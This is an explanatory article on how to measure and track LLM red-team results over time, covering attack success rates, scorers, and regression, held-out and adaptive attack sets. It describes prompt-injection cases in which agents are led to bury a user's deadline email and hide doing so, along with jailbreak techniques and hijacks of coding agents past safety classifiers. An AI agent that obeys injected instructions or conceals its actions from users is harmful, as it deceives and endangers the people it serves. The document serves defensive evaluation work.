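# Tracking red-team results over time to judge whether security measures make language models harder to attack

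## What a red-team result measures

Red teaming means attacking a system on behalf of the people responsible for it, to learn how it fails. To red-team a language model, people or other models write inputs meant to make it produce something its developer forbids. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who rewords or disguises a request until the model answers what it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker inserts instructions into text that the model processes. An injection is indirect when the instructions are in an email, a web page or a code file that the model reads while working for somebody else. Indirect injection matters most for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks.

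Red teaming began mainly as a way to collect examples of failure. Developers now also use it to produce percentages, which they compare across versions of a system. Whether a fall from 20% to 5% is progress depends on what the two percentages measure.

### The parts of a test

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants tried to hijack agents built on 13 different models. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check the inbox for urgent messages. One of the emails is fake marketing, and the participant writes part of its text. The participant wins if the agent marks an email about a critical deadline as read, leaves it out of the summary, and gives the user no sign that anything happened.

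The attack goal is the forbidden result, here burying the deadline email. An attempt is one try at that goal. The system under attack, called the target system, consists of the model, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), its tools, its settings and any filters around it. A scorer, which papers often call a "judge", decides whether an attempt succeeded. It can be a person, a fixed rule or another model. In most scenarios of this competition, the scorer had two stages. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then graded the agent's final reply, mainly on whether the attack stayed hidden. The attack suite is the set of attack goals and attacks. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that the scorer counts as successes.

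Dziemian and colleagues calculate attack success rate (ASR) by dividing successes by attempts. After removing duplicates, they had 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. But participants could look at the agent's response before choosing whether to ask for a verdict, and they asked only 67,634 times. Dividing the successes by that number gives 12.8%. Many jailbreak papers instead count attack goals, and treat a goal as reached if any one of several attempts reached it. People call all of these rates "ASR", so a figure without its denominator is close to useless for comparison.

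### One model, many rates

Even with the denominator settled, an ASR belongs to the whole arrangement of the test, and the model is only one part of that.

A red-team result depends on the attacker as well as the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested agents running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, the strongest attack in the existing public test suite worked 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks against this model, using a random subset of the user tasks, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best of these worked 81% of the time. The 11% measured how well the model resisted attacks that nobody had designed for it. The model is now old,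 but this limitation isn't specific to it.

The suite and the number of tries matter just as much. In Gray Swan's competition, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest ASR of all 13 models, at 0.5% of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on another Gray Swan benchmark, a single "very strong" attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, and an attacker with a hundred attempts succeeded 63% of the time. These results are compatible because the competition's denominator includes beginners' failed attempts, and its participants usually had to hide the attack as well as make it succeed. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that run over several turns of conversation, makes the general point that for attack methods that depend on searching, ASR partly measures how much searching the tester allowed.

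A red-team result also depends on the system around the model. According to Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment. In a graphical interface with extended thinking, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Adding safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. Opus 4.6 therefore has no single attack success rate, because these are different target systems that share a model.

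The choice of scorer can change the result more than anything else. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight kinds of attack on three small models whose weights anyone can download. One attack translated the forbidden requests into languages that are scarce in training data. Its success rate was 96.0% with a scorer that counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% with a scorer that used a language model to check for refusal and grade how specific and convincing the answer was. Nguyen and colleagues read the final responses from one of the models and found that 31 of 50 had just translated the request back into English. The first scorer counted these as successes because they contained no refusal phrase.

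It would be handy if one scorer were simply stricter than another, since a team could then apply a correction. It doesn't work out that way. A third scorer, a trained classifier, gave the translation attack 62.7%, far above the language model's figure, but gave an attack based on fictional scenarios 0%, where the language model gave it 37.3%. (The study used only 50 requests per model, and nobody has validated its language-model scorer in this setting. Nguyen and colleagues claim no statistical significance. I would not lean on the exact rates, but a gap of 93 points between two scorers is not a subtle effect.)

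### What the rate is an estimate of

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft Research, draws on statistics and on measurement theory from the social sciences. Its central idea is that an attack success rate (ASR) is an estimate of a true probability of success, which statisticians call the estimand, or more plainly, the target quantity. Two ASRs are worth comparing only for what they indicate about their target quantities.

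A threat model defines the target quantity, and it has three components. A success criterion *s* specifies which responses count as failures of the target system. A distribution of goals $\mathcal{D}$ specifies which forbidden requests are of interest, and how much weight each gets. The conditions cover the rest: what the attacker knows, what access and resources the attacker has, and which attack methods are in play. The tester must also say how individual attempts add up to success on a goal. In the simplest case, with one attempt per goal, the target quantity is

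$$\alpha = \mathbb{P}_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,s(L(\tau(P));\,P) = 1\,\right]$$

where *P* is a forbidden request drawn from the distribution, τ(*P*) is the attacker's altered version of it, and *L* is the target system. In words, α is the chance that the system's response to the altered request meets the criterion. Nobody can observe α directly. A tester has a finite list of *n* requests and a fallible scorer *J*, and computes

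$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(L(\tau(P_i));\,P_i).$$

The list stands in for the distribution, and the scorer for the criterion. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions.

One is conceptual coherence, which means that the two target quantities must be comparable. The paper gives an example from medicine. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one, that could be good evidence for the new treatment. But if the 65% referred to survival after two years and the 40% to survival after three, the comparison would be invalid however many patients the trial enrolled, because more people are alive after two years than after three whatever treatment they get.

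Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which a new attack method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The researchers who ran the comparison sampled 392 responses to each request for the new method and picked the most promising, but took only one response per request for the old method. A request with a 1% chance of success per response will succeed at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time, so the extra sampling alone could have produced the gap.

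The other condition is measurement validity, which means that each ASR must measure its own target quantity. The choice of requests can make an ASR invalid. One widely used set has ten "harmful" requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked them against the OpenAI policy they supposedly violate, and judged that complying would clearly break the policy in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in two. The scorer can also make an ASR invalid, in a way that is easy to miss. In an example from the paper, two systems both have a true success probability of 50%, and the scorer is right 80% of the time on each, but the expected ASRs are 46% and 60% because the scorer makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems' outputs. Running more attempts would make the estimates more precise but would not correct this error.

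(Precision in the definition isn't enough either. "The response contains the word 'hibiscus'" is a perfectly exact success criterion, as the paper points out, and it has nothing to do with safety.)

The distribution of goals seems to be the weakest part of this framework when it is applied to security. Patients in a trial come from an existing population, but testers can't sample the goals of future attackers, who will drop goals that don't work and return to those that do. In practice, testers choose the distribution themselves. This is less of a problem for a team that tracks its own system over time, because the team can use the same distribution in each test. But its conclusion then holds for the goals and conditions it chose, and extending it to attackers in general requires a further argument.

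### From two tests to a claim about change

For example, when Anthropic moved from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 in July 2026, an attacker's chance of succeeding in a single attempt fell from 0.5% to 0.2% on one benchmark, and the chance of succeeding within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) relayed these results in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

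The statement "Opus 5 scored lower than Opus 4.8" describes two tests. It is true as long as the testers counted correctly, but it doesn't cover attacks outside those tests.

"Opus 5 is harder to attack" is an inference. Boris Cherny of Anthropic made a similar one when he called the model "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The comparison looks fairly sound conceptually, because it uses the same benchmark and the same numbers of attempts. To be valid, it also needs a scorer that is about as accurate on the new model's responses as on the old one's, and attacks that test both models equally fairly. CAISI's experiment shows how the second requirement can fail. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the previously tested attacks much better than its predecessor, but attacks written for it succeeded 81% of the time. The old attacks alone therefore could not establish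 how much harder the new version was to attack. The 81% figure doesn't prove that the upgrade was worthless, because CAISI reported no equally tailored campaign against the predecessor.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that running exactly the same procedure every time is neither sufficient nor necessary for comparing results. If developers include a benchmark in the next version's training data, perhaps without the testers knowing, the second result no longer means what the first one did, even though the procedure is identical. Conversely, someone measuring toxic speech in Canada needs different test material in English and in French, but can compare the results if both tests use the same definition of toxic speech. Applied to red teaming, this suggests that two campaigns with different attacks could still estimate comparable quantities, provided that the goals, the success criterion and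 the attackers' resources match.

"The new safety training made Opus 5 harder to attack" is a causal claim, and it needs different evidence from the claim that Opus 5 became harder to attack. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish descriptive claims, inferential claims, and evaluative claims about whether a quantity is a good indicator of "safety" in the first place, but their scheme doesn't cover causal claims. Suppose a team adds an input filter in the same week that its supplier updates the underlying model, and the ASR falls from 20% to 8%. Even if both tests were sound and the system is now harder to attack, the filter may have caused all of the improvement or none of it, and the drop in ASR doesn't show which.

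### Red teaming without measurement

Chouldechova and colleagues concede that much red teaming doesn't need any of this. Often the purpose is to show that a system can fail in some way, or to find a kind of failure nobody had thought of, and one verified example is enough. Dziemian and colleagues' finding that all 13 models were vulnerable is of this type. It holds regardless of the competition's denominator or the uneven skill of its participants.

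A team can't interpret a change in the number of reported weaknesses until it knows how hard the red-teamers looked each time, and for what. Suppose, in another invented case, that red-teamers report twelve weaknesses in spring and five in autumn. The autumn system may be harder to attack, or the autumn team may have had three days instead of three weeks. Each of the seventeen reports is still worth acting on, whatever the reason for the drop.

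## Choosing the claim and the attacks that can support it

After a fix, a team wants to claim that its system is now harder to attack. That claim can mean at least three things, and each needs its own kind of test.

- **The recorded attacks no longer work.** To check this, the team replays its regression set, a collection of attacks that worked on an earlier version, unchanged against the new one.
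- **Related attacks no longer work either.** This takes a held-out set: attacks that nobody who builds or tunes the defences has seen.
- **An attacker who adapts now succeeds less often, or at greater cost.** This takes a fresh campaign, in which red-teamers search for new attacks against the current version and change their approach as it responds.

Replaying old attacks is by far the easiest of these tests to run, but the failure of those attacks does not alone show that attackers now have a harder time.

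### An invented example

Suppose a company's red team has recorded 50 attacks on its customer-service assistant. Just before a fix, the team replays them, and all 50 work. A colleague with no part in the fix writes 50 variants that use the same tricks in different words, and confirms that these work too. The red team has also run a two-week campaign in which it reached 24 of 60 attack goals. The developers then retrain the model, and the team repeats all three tests, with the same people and the same hours for the campaign.

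| Test | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Regression set | 50 of 50 attacks work | 4 of 50 |
| Held-out variants | 50 of 50 attacks work | 20 of 50 |
| Fresh campaign | 24 of 60 goals reached | 21 of 60 |

The company can say that 46 of its 50 recorded attacks no longer work, but not that "the recorded attacks no longer work", because four still do. If one of those four exposes customers' addresses, the company still has a serious security problem, even though the other 46 fail.

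The held-out variants show that the fix reaches beyond the recorded wording, since 30 attacks that the developers had never seen have stopped working. But the fix stopped 92% of the recorded attacks and only 60% of the variants, so some of the improvement on the regression set is specific to the attacks in it. An attacker whose old attack has failed can reword it. If every rewording had an independent 40% chance, two or three tries would be enough on average. (Rewordings of one attack probably tend to succeed or fail together, so in practice some old attacks would come back at once and others not at all.)

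The campaign gives almost no support to the claim about an attacker who adapts. The share of goals reached fell from 40% to 35%, a difference of three goals in 60, which luck alone could easily produce. The result also doesn't show that the fix was useless against such an attacker, because a campaign of this size could easily miss a real fall of ten percentage points.

Successful attacks might still take more effort on the new version. If the red team's log showed that a typical success took 6 attempts on the old version and 40 on the new one, the company would have some evidence of this, even though the number of goals reached had hardly changed. A team that logs only its successes can't make this comparison.

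So it could fairly announce that the fix stopped most of the attacks the company knew about and more than half of their close variants, but it has no good evidence yet that the fix stops an attacker who keeps trying.

### What a regression set is good for

A regression set takes few resources to run, so a team can repeat it as often as it likes to catch old faults that come back. Faults can come back even if the team hasn't changed the system. Promptfoo's *Detecting Model Drift with Red Teaming*, documentation for a testing tool, lists updates by the model's supplier among the causes, along with fine-tuning, edited prompts and adjusted filters. It recommends rerunning the same test cases because newly generated ones vary in ways that can hide a change or look like one. If the attacks, settings and scorer stay the same, a change in the result must come from the target system or from chance.

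Known attacks also often still work. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt 30 published attack methods and ran them on ten models. Twenty of the methods succeeded at least half the time on six or more of the models. The study tested methods rather than frozen prompts, so its result doesn't directly apply to replaying old prompts. But if published techniques still break a system, evaluators don't need an expensive campaign to show that it is weak.

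Replaying a regression set can mislead because a model can answer the same input differently each time. When CAISI attempted each attack 25 times on five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose to 80%, from 57% with a single attempt. An attack that fails on one replay may therefore still work. The same randomness also makes a fix look more effective than it is. Attacks enter the set because they worked at least once, and if each of 50 had only an even chance of working, about 25 would fail on the next replay even without a fix. This is why the team in the example replayed its attacks on the old version first.

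A set made up only of attacks that worked on the old version also can't reveal a new weakness, because the new version can only match the old result or improve on it. A fix that blocks these attacks but makes the model vulnerable to others will appear only to have improved security.

### Keeping some attacks from the developers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with held-out attacks. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and in auto mode a classifier decides which of its actions to block. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, and Apollo then tested it on other attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier caught about half of the attacks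 it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and held-out attacks combined, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The 2% loss is easy to overlook. If the old classifier missed 12 of 100 attacks, catching half of those stops 6 more, but missing 2% of the other 88 lets nearly 2 through, which cancels almost a third of the gain. Replaying only the past misses would have shown the gain but not the loss. It seems worth keeping some attacks that the old version resisted in the test set, along with those that beat it, and reporting the two groups separately.

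The fall from 12% to 7% is weaker evidence about unseen attacks than it looks, because it combines results from attacks that Anthropic had studied and attacks it hadn't. Only the result on the held-out attacks tests whether the fix generalises.

How much a held-out set can show also depends on how its attacks are related to the known ones. Resisting light paraphrases is fairly easy, so it is weaker evidence than resisting attacks that pursue new goals, use another language or run in a different setting. Attacks can work in settings they weren't written for. The ones that CAISI's red-teamers wrote for a simulated office workspace also worked in simulated travel, Slack and banking environments. The claim that "related attacks no longer work" is too vague to check unless the team defines "related", preferably before it sees the results.

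### Letting the attacker adapt

Testers still write a held-out set in advance, so its attacks can't adapt to the defence. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude Opus 5 in auto mode had succeeded. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that later that month an outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, hijacked the same model in the same mode in three or four of every five runs, depending on the set-up.

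Anthropic's result of zero successful attacks came from a respectable test. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 scenarios ten times each and did not share them with Anthropic. The same attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode. But the testers had optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas Rehberger tailored his to the system he was attacking. Heaton (2026) writes in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that the zero means this configuration resisted these 72 attacks.

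Rehberger ran each set-up only five times, and he says these small samples don't give a general success rate. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Anthropic told him the behaviour was working as designed, so he and Anthropic may disagree on what counts as a failure. His result still shows that the zero doesn't extend to an attacker who adapts.

CAISI found the same gap on a larger scale when its red-teamers wrote attacks for the specific model they were testing, which raised the attack success rate from 11% to 81%. The problem also extends beyond one product. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority of them.

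CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. If the same holds between versions of one system, attacks collected from a weak old version will do badly against a stronger new one, and their failure will be weak evidence of how well the new version resists attacks made for it.

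A team can learn more from a fresh campaign by also replaying its new attacks on the old version. If most of them work on the old version while the old attacks fail on the new one, that is some evidence that the new version is harder to attack. But attacks may transfer poorly in both directions. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) found that attacks replayed between generations of Google's Gemma models succeeded only 1.4–7.9% of the time in either direction, compared with 12.3–33.7% for a fresh search on each generation. When so few attacks transfer, replays mostly show that the two versions have different weaknesses.

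A fresh campaign is slow and expensive, and nobody can repeat it exactly, because the red-teamers learn as they go. Its result also depends heavily on who is attacking. On a subset of Nasr and colleagues' scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while their human participants collectively succeeded in every case. If they had used only the automated search, the defences would have looked considerably better. They conclude that no test of this kind can prove a defence robust, and that it can show at most that determined attempts to break the defence failed.

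The limits of the attackers' skill matter less when comparing two versions of a model than when judging whether either is safe. A team that gives the same attackers the same goals and hours on both versions can learn whether those attackers now do worse, even if better ones would do well against both. But it can't compare this year's campaign with last year's replay.

### How a regression set wears out

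A regression set detects when an old fault returns, and its success rate serves as a measure of how hard the system is to attack. With use, the success rate becomes a worse measure of that difficulty, but the set remains quite good at detecting old faults.

The most obvious cause is that developers train on the attacks they know about. OpenAI says its internal automated red teaming found a new class of prompt injections against Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent, which led it to ship a newly trained model and stronger safeguards. According to ITPro, OpenAI does this continuously, "prioritizing the attacks where the target agents currently fail". This is sensible security work, but once developers have trained a model on an attack, replaying that attack mainly tests whether the training worked.

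Filters can learn the wording of known attacks too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models, classifiers meant to catch harmful requests before they reach the main model. Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections, but only 33.8% of 145 prompts created for the study. All ten did worse on the new prompts, though the gap for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was only 6.5 percentage points.

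Young suggests that the public prompts had leaked into training data. That is plausible but not proven, because many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as research or business tasks and may have been harder. The small gap for Granite-Guardian suggests that wear varies a good deal between filters.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case. The detector protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data, but scored zero on 200 prompts it had not seen. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. *GuardNet* calls this memorisation. But the unseen set, JBB-Behaviors, consists of harmful and harmless requests rather than injections, so some of the drop may be because protectai-v2 wasn't built to detect harmful requests.

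Attacks can also become less useful as tests without any decision by the team. Once someone publishes them, they can end up in the next model's training data, and a team that rents its model from a supplier usually has no way to find out. Such a team's best warning is probably the gap between the attack success rates on its regression set and on a recent held-out set. In the invented example, 8% of the recorded attacks still worked, against 40% of the variants. If that gap widens from version to version, the regression rate is becoming a less useful measure.

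### Moving attacks from one set to another

New attacks for the regression set come from new red-team campaigns. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) divides the work into an exploration stage, in which people or automated attackers search for failures, and a consolidation stage, in which the team turns some of the successful attacks into reproducible tests. The team should check that each attack it selects works more than once, and should remove near-duplicates. If twenty phrasings of one trick stay in the set, they will be counted as twenty weaknesses, and a single fix that blocks them all will be counted as twenty fixes.

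The team can randomly select some of the new attacks to hold out before the developers see any of them. The developers can't study the attacks that are withheld, so a reasonable compromise is to explain the weakness to them in full and withhold only particular variants. If the weakness is so serious that the developers need every example, the team should hand over all of them and have someone else write new variants.

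A held-out attack becomes part of the regression set as soon as a developer has seen it. Developers can also learn from the scores alone. A team that tries ten fixes and keeps the one with the best held-out result has tuned its system to the held-out set, even if nobody on the team has read the attacks. So it makes sense to run this set rarely, perhaps only on versions that are otherwise ready for release.

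Teams can run the regression set after every change to the model, prompt, tools or filters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) would require every new deployment to pass the whole set before release. Teams that use a supplier's model also need scheduled runs, because the model can change without notice. Promptfoo suggests running existing tests daily and generating new ones weekly or monthly. But a tool's new prompts count as a fresh campaign only if the tool adapts them to the target's responses.

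There is no established interval between red-team campaigns. It is natural to run a new one when the team changes the underlying model, adds a tool that gives an agent more power, or adds a defence whose effect it wants to claim. A campaign every few months also makes sense for a system that hasn't changed, because attackers' methods improve.

Once developers have trained on an attack, it can be dropped from the trend but kept in the test set. Its failure is no longer good evidence of general progress, but the team would still want to know if it started working again. If running costs matter, attacks that have failed on several versions in a row can be run monthly instead of daily. Deleting an attack makes sense when its target no longer exists, for instance because the company has removed the tool it exploited.

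Adding attacks also distorts the trend. If the team in the example adds 20 newly discovered attacks, all of which work, the success rate on its regression set rises from 8% (4 in 50) to 34% (24 in 70), although the system hasn't changed. The team can avoid this distortion by labeling each batch with the date of the campaign that produced it and tracking each batch separately.

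## What to record for every attempt and every weakness

To compare dated batches of attacks, or the effort behind each success, testers need records that go back to the first test. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that faults in a comparison are "often infeasible to correct for post hoc" unless the testers logged their data in great detail. They ran new experiments for their paper because the existing logs weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

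A tester who saves only the average success rate can miss differences between sampling settings, as one of those experiments shows. In it, Llama 2 chat models received each of 100 harmful requests 49 times under each of 49 settings. Under nearly every setting, about 20% of attempts succeeded. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, because the successes were spread over more requests.

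Three linked records cover most of what a team will need:

- **The attempt record** describes one attack conversation or agent run.
- **The weakness record** follows one fault from its discovery to its repair, and beyond if it comes back.
- **The change log** dates every change to the target system and to the test.

The examples below are invented, and use the customer-service assistant from the previous section.

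### The attempt record

| Field | Invented entry | Later question |
|---|---|---|
| Number and date | A-2214, 3 June 2026, 14:05 | Was this before or after a given change? |
| Attack goal | G-07: obtain another customer's address | Did both tests pursue the same goals? |
| Model version | assistant-2026-05-14 | Is this the model from the last test? |
| Other configuration | System prompt v12; order-lookup tool v3; no input filter; low reasoning; temperature 0.7 | Which part of the target system changed? |
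| Attack and origin | K-031 [text withheld]; written by hand in the March campaign; developers saw it on 20 March | Does this attack still count as held out? |
| Attacker | Red-teamer 4 | Did the system improve, or did the attackers change? |
| Budget | Try 6 of at most 40; 25 minutes so far | Does a success now take more effort? |
| Random seed | 8841 | Can the team repeat this run? |
| Transcript | File T-2214, with all messages, tool calls and errors | Would a better scorer reach a different verdict? |
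| Verdicts | Rule v2: failure. Model scorer v5: success. Person: success | Did the system change, or only the scoring? |
| Result | Success; weakness W-019 | Which attempts are the evidence for this weakness? |

In this attempt, the rule checked for a complete address in a single message, but the assistant had split the address over two. If the team had saved only the final "success", it could not have discovered that its rule misses split addresses.

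The random seed is a number that fixes the random choices a program makes, so that the program can make them again. It helps most with attacks that software generates. A hosted model may still answer differently with the same seed, so the seed is no substitute for the transcript. (In some documentation, including Microsoft's and that of the industry consortium MLCommons, a "seed" is a starting prompt, which is a different thing.)

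An attack's origin is worth recording because attacks tuned on a model put that model at a disadvantage. For this reason, the rules of MLCommons's jailbreak benchmark exclude any model that helped to create the attacks. But *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that one attack used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write its prompts, and that a compressed copy of the same model, served as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo, was among the eight systems tested. The team noticed only after it had collected the responses.

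Since the team knew which attack was affected, it could work out how much damage the mistake might have done. The attack supplied about one eleventh of the model's attack prompts. Let *R* be the share of responses that broke the rules across all eleven attacks. In the worst case the suspect attack succeeded every time, and the other ten then average

$$\frac{11R - 1}{10} = R - \frac{1 - R}{10}.$$

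So leaving the attack out could lower the rate by at most (1 − *R*)/10. If *R* were 40%, that would be 6 percentage points. Maple and colleagues say that the correction would not change the model's grade, and that the next version will compare the underlying models instead of the names they are served under. The team had also used this model, along with two others, to choose the settings for its attacks, and the bound doesn't account for any effect of that.

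### The weakness record

| Field | Invented entry | Later question |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | W-019: gives out another customer's address | Is this a new weakness or an old one? |
| Severity | High, on scale v2; set by the security lead | Are the remaining weaknesses less serious? |
| First sighting | 12 March 2026, attempt A-1873 | How long did the weakness stay open? |
| Affected versions | 3.0 and 3.1; on 2.9, 0 of 20 replays worked | Did a particular release introduce it? |
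| Fix | Change C-41, 8 June | Which change should have removed it? |
| Retests | 10 June: 0 of 20 worked. 1 July: 3 of 20 worked | Did the fix last? |
| Status | Reopened 1 July | How often do fixes fail? |

The date of first sighting is when somebody found the weakness, which may be long after it appeared. To learn whether a release made the model easier to attack, a team has to replay the attack on earlier versions and record the results.

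Retest results need to include the number of tries, because "passed" alone could mean a single try. An attack that works one time in ten has about a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row.

When a weakness returns, the team should reopen the old record. If the team opens a new one each time, a weakness that developers have tried to fix five times will look like five successful repairs.

Each severity rating should include a note of who judged it and how. DefectDojo is a system companies use to track security weaknesses. According to its *Promptfoo (LLM eval & red-teaming)*, DefectDojo takes severity from the results of promptfoo's red-team tests, but marks failures from promptfoo's ordinary tests as "Medium" because they carry no severity rating. A chart of medium-severity weaknesses could therefore include many whose severity nobody has assessed.

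### The change log

| Date | Part changed | Invented entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Target system | C-41: retrained model replaces assistant-2026-05-14 | Fix for W-019 and others |
| 9 June | Test | C-42: model scorer v5 replaced by v6 | v5 missed partial addresses |
| 15 June | Test | C-43: 20 attacks added to the regression set | New campaign |
| 24 June | Target system | C-44: system prompt v12 replaced by v13 | Shorter replies |

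If the success rate falls between 3 June and 10 June, the log shows that the retraining isn't the only possible cause, because the scorer changed in the same week. The log also helps the team investigate why W-019 returned in July. They can check the new system prompt first, since it is the only change to the target system between the two retests. That change wasn't made for security reasons, so a log limited to security fixes would have left it out.

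The relevant date for a change is the day it reached the system under test, which can be some time after a developer approved it. Promptfoo recommends always testing in the same environment, either the live product or a trial copy, and keeping the test configuration under version control. Version control lets the team recover any earlier configuration and see who changed it.

### What current tools save

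Software can fill in much of the attempt record. Four open-source testing tools document what they store: the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect (in *inspect_ai.log*), Microsoft's PyRIT (in *Memory Data Types*), NVIDIA's vulnerability scanner garak (in *Reporting*), and promptfoo (in *Output Formats*).

| Tool | Configuration | Attempts | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Model, generation settings, code revision, package versions, changes made during a run | Full messages, errors, retries, and any limit that stopped the attempt | Every score, with a history of later edits |
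| PyRIT | Identifiers for the target, attack and scorer, built from their parameters | Prompt before and after the attack altered it; error status | Score, scorer and the reason given; outcome may be "undetermined" |
| garak | Tool version, target name, choice of attacks and detectors | Full report, plus a separate log of successes | Results from each detector |
| promptfoo | Prompts, model providers, test configuration | Outputs and overall statistics | Pass or fail for each test |

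Inspect keeps the most thorough record of the run itself. It records whether the test code had uncommitted edits, in which case the revision number doesn't fully identify the code. It saves conversations in full, but by default it keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in errors, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. Logging every raw call takes more space, but the raw responses often include the exact model version. Inspect can also export a run's configuration to a file that a team can use to rerun the test.

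PyRIT stores the original prompt beside the altered one and lists the converters (the programs that altered it). A team can later use this record to tell two attacks apart, even if they began with the same request.

Somebody has to enter by hand whether a developer has read an attack and how long a red-teamer spent finding it, because no tool can detect either. Inspect and PyRIT both have free-form fields for this information.

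### Omissions that spoil a record

#### A moving model name

The record should contain the model's dated version, because many suppliers offer a name, such as "assistant-latest", that always points to their newest model. If the record contains only that name, tests run in spring and autumn appear to cover the same model when they may not. If the supplier doesn't offer a dated version, recording the exact time of each attempt at least lets the team check its results against the supplier's announcements.

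Good tooling doesn't remove this problem. PyRIT calculates a hash, a kind of fingerprint, from each component's parameters, so the hash changes whenever a parameter does. But if the supplier replaces the model behind an unchanged name, the parameters and the hash stay the same.

Promptfoo caches results on disk by default and looks them up by provider, prompt and configuration. If a provider updates a model without announcing it, a replay could therefore return the old model's answers and wrongly show that nothing had changed. A team should turn the cache off for such tests or record which responses were new. Inspect logs a related case, called "fallbacks", in which a different model answers instead of the one requested.

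Even a dated version won't be available for ever, so any test that needs it has to happen before it is withdrawn. MLCommons selected ten systems for its benchmark, but two never completed the evaluation because the hosting service changed its offering shortly after the selection.

#### Only the successes

Garak's log of successful attacks is convenient for developers, who need to see what went wrong. It is also the file that DefectDojo imports. According to DefectDojo's *Garak (LLM vulnerability scanner)*, DefectDojo merges successes with the same attack, target and detector into one finding and counts them.

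Recording only successful attacks makes sense for repairing faults, but the team also needs to keep garak's full report to calculate a success rate. The attempts scored as failures are also the only place to look for successful attacks that the scorer missed.

#### Errors counted as refusals

Suppose 40 of 200 attempts succeed on the old version, a rate of 20%. On the new version, 28 of 200 succeed, the model refuses 112 times, and 60 attempts return nothing. If the team counts the empty responses as refusals, the rate is 28 in 200, or 14%, and the new version looks better. If it leaves them out, the rate is 28 in 140, or 20%, the same as on the old version.

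The right figure depends on why the responses were empty. If the supplier's service was overloaded, the empty responses provide no evidence about security, and 20% is the better estimate. If a new filter blocked the responses, the defence worked, and 14% is correct. Nobody can tell later which figure is right unless the record includes the cause.

Tools differ in how they handle blocked responses and errors. PyRIT's error status separates blocked responses from processing errors. Promptfoo calculates its attack success rate from passes and failures only, excluding errors. garak keeps a separate count of outputs it can't score and excludes them from the total. This is sensible for outages but misleading if the excluded outputs include responses blocked by a filter.

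Empty responses can also inflate a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a study by Huang and colleagues in which the scorer marked some responses as successes although they contained only an end-of-text marker or a placeholder for an unknown word. Huang and colleagues found these cases by looking at the responses and filtered them out.

#### Only the final score

A team that has kept the full transcripts can rescore old attempts with a new scorer. But it also needs the original verdicts and the exact version of the scorer that produced them. If the scorer is a language model, the version includes the model, its settings and the wording of its instructions. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox for testing models against attacks, notes that results from such scorers are hard to compare across studies because the instructions and models differ.

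The partial ratings behind each verdict are worth keeping too. In the MLCommons benchmark, scorers rate whether a response treats harmful behaviour as acceptable and, separately, whether it gives practical help, and a fixed rule combines the two. When nine people rated the same 40 responses, their reliability (where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 and 0.63 for the two ratings. So people often reached the same verdict for different reasons, which a record of verdicts alone would not show.

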